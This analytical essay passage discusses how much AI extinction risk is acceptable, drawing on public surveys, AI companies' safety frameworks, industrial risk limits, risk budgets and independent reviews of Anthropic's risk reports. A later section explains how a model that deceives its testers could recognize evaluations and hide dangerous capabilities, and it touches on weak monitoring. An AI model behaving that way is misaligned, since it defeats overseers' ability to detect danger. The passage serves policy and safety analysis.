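Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. The closest recent test of such a trade is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, a sample that AcademicJobs' *Unveiling Australia's AI Safety Gap* describes as nationally representative. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

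If those answers reflect expected utility and "catastrophe" means extinction, half the respondents think the benefits are worth less than 1/99 of what extinction would destroy. Yet in the simplest version of Bostrom's model, 20 extra years of life alone would justify a 33% risk. Respondents may think that extinction is far worse than their own death, or that the world can deal with climate change without AI. They may also distrust those offering the benefits, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

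We also can't tell from the answer whether someone's utility has a ceiling. Two people with 40 years left might each accept at most a 1% risk of extinction for 20 more years of life for everyone. One has a ceiling and has already reached 97% of it. The other's utility rises in proportion to years of life without limit, but they think extinction would be as bad as losing 1,980 years of their own life, because of everything else it would destroy.

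| Extra years of life | Highest acceptable risk, with a ceiling | Highest acceptable risk, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 2.9% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 3.0% | 91% |

To tell these people apart, a survey would have to offer the same respondents larger and larger benefits and see whether the risk they accepted levelled off. Even then, some people might accept no more than a low risk only because they didn't believe a life of 20,000 years was possible.

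Noetel reports that 80% of respondents to the Australian survey would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. By the rule for launching now or later, this delay is worthwhile if it loses less than about 4.5% of the value of success. At the present death rate, about 8% of people would die during those ten years, so someone who cared only about living people's lifespans, and expected AI to extend them enormously, should oppose the delay. A majority of respondents supported even 50-year delays, although many of them would be dead by then. Most respondents apparently either care about the people who come after them or don't expect AI to do much for their own lives.

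Another result is harder to interpret as a break-even risk. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. If that were the highest risk of extinction they would accept, they would have to value success with AI only about one part in 30 million more than the present, which hardly anyone can believe. More likely, respondents expect engineers to make AI safe, as they have made aircraft safe, and were not weighing its benefits against a chance of extinction.

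American polls show widespread caution about AI, but pollsters generally don't ask what probability of catastrophe people would accept. Public First polled Americans online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the country's lead. Forty-eight percent supported pausing the development of more advanced AI, and 31% wanted it to continue.

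*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Support for a pause doesn't show anyone's break-even risk. One supporter may accept a risk of up to 1% and think the actual risk is 5%, while another may accept up to 20% and think it is 50%.

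It is also unclear whether people have extinction in mind when they call AI risky. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% considered it so for themselves. Fear of extinction would not explain this gap, because an AI that killed everyone would be as dangerous to the respondent as to society.

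National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* also casts doubt on Decker's guess about immortality. To extend lifespans past 120, 20% of respondents would accept higher taxes and 13% smaller pensions, while a quarter said no trade-off would be acceptable. None of the reported trade-offs involved a risk of death, though, and living past 120 is a much smaller benefit than living for ever.

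*Should we build ASI* (Kruger) is an open web vote on a more direct question. It offers a 90% chance of a utopia in which all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance that every human dies. The AI gets built only if most people vote yes. If voters follow expected utility, count extinction as zero and expect the status quo otherwise, a yes means that this utopia is worth at least 1.11 times as much to them as the present. Anyone can vote, so the totals can't be taken as world opinion, but a representative survey could use similar wording and vary the 10% risk.

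Even then, a stated limit might not predict how people would act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, and others may not fully believe their own answer. If voters treat a likely extinction as a minor issue, their answers about a 1% risk are a weak basis for estimating how much utility they attach to survival.

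## What the argument implies for AI companies' risk thresholds

AI companies for now set their own limits on risk. They publish these in safety frameworks, which list the dangers a company watches for and the precautions it will take before training or releasing a model that might cause them. A simple limit based on the break-even formula would be a probability of catastrophe above which the company stops. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such number in their frameworks.

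### Limits on what a model can do

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes four capabilities that call for stronger precautions. Two are different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. The others are the ability to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models, and the ability to automate research. For each, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. For sabotage, they should show that their AI systems won't cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic gives no figure for "substantially", so a reader can't tell whether one extra percentage point of extinction risk would count.

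OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI's safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it had strengthened this standard. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

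A single category for severe harm covers losses of very different sizes. Extinction would kill about 1.6 million times as many people as a disaster with 5,000 deaths. If utility is proportional to lives, a company that would accept a 1% risk of the smaller disaster should accept at most a 1 in 160 million risk of extinction for the same benefit.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring the danger to be measurable makes the framework easier to apply, but it may leave no threshold for dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

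The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. All three companies therefore use capabilities as warning signs and leave the acceptable level of risk to their own judgement.

### How benefits and rivals can loosen a limit

Anthropic promises to explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is the same comparison as in the break-even formula. Anthropic doesn't name any level of risk that benefits could never justify, so nothing in its policy corresponds to a ceiling on utility. OpenAI's test is whether its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and that test doesn't become easier to pass as the promised benefits grow.

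Competitors can loosen the limits more directly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed only to its own plans and presented the stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

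Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that can automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, it may claim that its models add little to the risk other companies already impose. If that claim is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

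OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

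| Company | What calls for more precautions | Standard to meet | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | A strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Can justify going ahead, or require a delay |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability to cause severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Can loosen the requirements |
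| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Risk reduced to an acceptable level | Can affect whether the company follows the protocols |

Every company can be right that its own model adds little risk, even when the total risk is high. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 23%, but each model adds only about four percentage points. If all five models instead share a flaw with a 20% chance of being fatal, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference. The people exposed still face the whole 20%, which is the figure to compare with their break-even risk.

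### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts some pressure on companies to explain what risk they find acceptable. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, normally requires a company to define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk. The tiers must refer to what models can do, and may also refer to risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also include a safety margin, justify its criteria, and hold back a model if it judges the risk unacceptable.

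The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. In principle, one company could set a limit of 1% and another 20%, as long as each could justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. The code also doesn't specify how large a benefit must be to justify a given risk, or whether utility has a ceiling.

### The case for stating a probability

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company defines its risk tolerance (the maximum risk it will accept) as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

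Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The assessment dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and it measures written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

A company that decides its precautions are good enough has accepted whatever risk remains, even if it never states how much risk it will tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't see how much risk the company has accepted, and they can't easily tell when it has weakened its standards.

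Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make a more qualified case for numerical risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be, for example, that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds directly address how much risk is too much. The main drawback is that people can't yet estimate the risks reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

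The two kinds of threshold are hard to connect. Suppose a company will accept a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone start a pandemic. If 1,000 people a year would try, the model must not raise each person's chance of success by more than about one in ten million. No test could measure such a small increase. The company might instead test for a specific skill, such as guiding a novice through a step at which most attempts fail. This is practical, but the company would largely be guessing how that skill relates to the one in 10,000 risk.

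A numerical threshold can also give false comfort. If a company can release a model when the estimated risk is below 1%, its staff have an incentive to find assumptions that produce 0.9%. But vaguely worded thresholds can be abused in the same way and are harder to check, so a better safeguard is to have someone outside the company make the estimate. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

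### Limits for reactors and factories

Industrial regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and one above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. The limit is higher for workers partly because they accept the risk in return for a wage. Benefits and consent therefore raise the limit only tenfold.

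Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear accident should raise the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a plant by no more than 0.1%, or about one in two million a year. If the risk of extinction without AI were 0.1% a year, a similar rule would let AI add only one in a million a year.

These limits are far below most of the break-even risks in economic models of AI. Even with γ at 3, Jones's growth model allows a one-time extinction risk of about 2%. But a single power station offers much less than permanent fast economic growth, and there are other ways to generate electricity. Industrial limits are therefore weak evidence about what risk people should accept for an exceptionally large benefit that they couldn't get any other way.

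It is also unclear how to apply limits for ordinary accidents to human extinction. The British limit for individuals would allow everyone on Earth to face a one in 10,000 risk of death each year, or about 1% over a century, whether they would die separately or all at once. But regulators have separate guidelines for accidents that kill many people together. The British one treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. A Dutch guideline allows an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

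| Rule, extended to eight billion deaths | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|
| British limit for each member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| British guideline for 50 deaths, tightened in proportion to deaths | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch guideline, tightened with the square of deaths | about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Nobody designed these rules for extinction, and the last two would forbid almost any activity with a conceivable chance of causing it. The enormous gap shows that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and the growth model assumes that it is not.

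Engineers can also check their risk estimates against experience. US regulators use a benchmark of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and five large ones have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years, so the industry has done worse than the benchmark. Estimates of the risk that an AI kills everyone can't be corrected this way, because no one would survive the event to revise them.

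### One budget for all releases

A ceiling on utility limits the total extinction risk that is acceptable, not the risk from each new model. In Häggström's example, a 2% risk is accepted again with every release. If the risks are independent, 35 releases bring the total to about 51%. To keep the total under 5%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.15%.

If the highest acceptable total is *T* and there will be *n* equally risky, independent releases, each can have a risk of at most

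1 − (1 − *T*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

which is roughly *T*/*n* when *T* is small.

| Highest total risk | 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% each | 0.03% each | 0.01% each |
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 0.64% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 0.69% |

The risks may not be independent. If the models share a flaw that would either be fatal at the first release or never, a 2% risk per release is also a 2% risk in total. Suppose instead that, as far as anyone knows, AI is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 4% risk per release. The first release then has an average risk of 2%, but the total for 35 releases is about 38%, not 51%, because there may be no danger at all. People would also become more confident with each safe release, but only to a limited extent, since later models will be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

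Expected utility theory requires each release to pass the break-even test by itself, rather than stay under a fixed risk limit. A release with a 2% risk must therefore raise utility by at least 2.04%. Three such releases would together have to raise it by at least 6.2%, which is impossible if the ceiling is 5% above the present level. A person with that ceiling could therefore accept at most two of them, however large the third one's benefits were. If every release passes this test, the total risk can never exceed the ceiling's limit of 1 − 1/*M*.

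Without a ceiling, 35 such releases can all pass the test if each makes the world slightly more than 2% better. Humanity would then probably be extinct, but if it survived, the world would be at least twice as good as it is now. Someone with unbounded utility has to accept this result, just as a risk-neutral player has to keep accepting Cowen's bet.

An early release uses up part of a company's risk budget, which might leave too little for a later, more valuable one. A model that could cure cancer should get a larger share of the budget than a chatbot that is slightly better than the last one, even though dividing the budget equally would be simpler. The budget also has to cover models that the company trains or uses internally but doesn't release.

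METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, considers regularly assessing a whole company more promising than assessing one model at a time. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work somewhat like this. They come out every three to six months and cover all its public models and some internal ones. But Anthropic doesn't add up the risks from successive reports or deduct them from a fixed total.

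A single company can't keep humanity's total risk within an acceptable limit by itself. If five companies each followed the AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% a month, and their risks were independent, the total risk would reach 45% within a year. A regulator or an agreement would therefore have to divide the overall limit between companies and stop new ones from starting with a full allowance of their own.

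### Risk that nobody needs to take

A threshold set at the break-even risk would be a poor target, because society would expect to gain nothing from a release at that level. If success would raise utility by 5%, the break-even risk is about 4.8%. At a 1% risk, the same release would raise expected utility by about 4%.

It is therefore worth giving up some of the gain from success to reduce risks that are already below the limit. With the same 5% gain, reducing the risk from 3% to 2% would justify giving up about a fifth of that gain. Delay can also reduce risk, and is worthwhile if the share of the value of success it loses is smaller than the reduction in risk.

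British safety law has a similar rule. Operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of another would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. An employer can't leave a dangerous machine unguarded just because the risk to its workers is below one in 1,000 a year. A comparable rule for AI would require a company to show that its total risk is below the limit and that it has taken every precaution worth its cost.

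In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and societies do, rather than being fixed, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it. That is a good reason to reduce avoidable risk, but companies still need a limit, because the remaining risk may be too high even after they have taken every sensible precaution.

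### Promises of enormous benefits

Anthropic's promise to weigh benefits against risks raises a further problem, because a company can promise almost any benefit. Suppose a company claims that its next model would make the world a million times better, and a regulator gives this claim a 10% chance of being true and otherwise expects a 5% improvement. If utility is proportional to value, the regulator should accept a 99.999% risk of extinction, even though it thinks the company's claim is probably false.

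If utility has a ceiling, the claim has much less effect. On the curve from the double-or-nothing game, with a ceiling 25% above the present level, the claim would raise the risk the regulator should accept from about 1% to about 3.3%. Claiming a billionfold improvement instead of a millionfold one would make no noticeable difference.

Someone who rejects an upper bound on utility can still distrust a company's promises of enormous benefits. The company has more reason to exaggerate the benefits than to understate them, and it may be able to offer the same benefits later at a lower risk. A regulator could therefore require strong evidence of a benefit before raising the limit on acceptable risk. But this requirement only restricts what companies can claim. If utility has no upper bound and the evidence for an enormous benefit is good, the regulator has no principled reason to stop raising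 the limit at 5%, or even at 90%.

### How well can a company show that its risk is low?

In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments and accepted several of the conclusions, but found serious weaknesses in the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticized part of the evidence, a survey of how people used the model, for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

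Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk that its models would pursue harmful aims of their own in high-stakes settings. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also used words to express its confidence in its main claims. For example, it judged it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere had gone unnoticed.

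Words like "low" are too vague for a risk budget. If "low" means a 1% risk per release, 35 independent releases have a total risk of about 30%. If it means 0.01%, the total is about 0.35%. Most people who want to limit total risk to 5% would reject the first and accept the second.

In October, METR's reviewers examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker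 than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' only source was Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. Under its own policy, Anthropic allows a safety case to rely heavily on models' limited capabilities at first, but expects it to need other evidence later. The October review suggests that this other evidence was not yet good enough.

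Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and safe models always pass the company's tests. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. To bring this below 0.15%, the tests would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models. If there is also a 10% chance that a dangerous model can recognize every test and behave well in it, a model that passes otherwise perfect tests still has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

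Häggström raised this problem with testing in 2025. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model that can deceive its testers might hide what it can do. Testing such a model works only if the testers already know that it won't deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. The problem is worst for catastrophic risks, because a model might have good reason to behave well until a harmful attempt had a real chance of success.

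Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science isn't ready for outsiders to check companies' claims the way auditors check accounts. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control, and it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

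A threshold that looks precise can still leave a company's decision unsettled. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, largely because of AI's own contributions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said its AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a best estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

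In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold. METR added in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

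### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company had judged that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

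The delay is an example of a company reducing risk without waiting for a formal threshold to require it. But Anthropic gave no estimate of the risk before or after the delay, so outsiders can't tell how much the risk fell or whether six weeks was long enough.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the delay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years. He thinks this would probably also require an international agreement, since the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

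Society also loses little from a short postponement. For someone who cares only about very long lives for people now alive, a delay of two or three days loses about 0.005% of the value of success. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about one in 20,000, which better security alone might achieve. A six-week delay may still be a serious competitive setback for Anthropic, since Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As with other precautions, most of the benefit goes to people who don't bear the loss.

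### When nobody can measure the probability

If people can't tell whether a release has a 0.1% or a 1% risk, they can't use a limit of 0.15% to settle whether to allow it. Under expected utility theory, they would still average the possibilities. If three estimates of the risk, 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, seem equally plausible, the average is about 3.4%, and almost all of it comes from the highest estimate. Refining the two lower estimates would hardly change the average, so the most useful evidence would show whether the 10% estimate could be right. To keep the average below 0.15%, people would need to be at least 98.5% sure that the 10% estimate was wrong.

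In practice, a threshold's effect often depends on what a company does when it is unsure whether a model has reached it. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Because of this doubt, OpenAI paused parts of the model's development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic's threshold for automated research takes effect only if the company determines that its models have met it, so similar doubt at Anthropic did not lead to a pause.

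Astra stayed on track for a wide release despite the decision to act on doubt, as thezvi reported in *AI #181*, and OpenAI has since released it. A threshold that requires more safeguards can allow a release as long as the safeguards work. A limit on extinction risk would also require the company to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it. With present methods, a strict version of this rule might block every advanced model, including safe ones. That could be reasonable if the delay would produce better tests, but it becomes harder to defend if the tests never improve and the world without AI has serious dangers of its own. Putting the burden on critics instead would let companies take large risks just because nobody could measure them.

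How precisely people need to estimate risk also depends on where they place the ceiling on utility. Someone who would accept a 50% risk for AI's benefits doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 1% or 5%, but someone whose limit is 2% does. If they have to divide that 2% between 35 releases, they need to tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. METR's reviews suggest that nobody can yet estimate risk that precisely for the most capable models. People with a low ceiling therefore have the most reason to insist that developers prove their models safe, and to expect that developers will often fail to do so.
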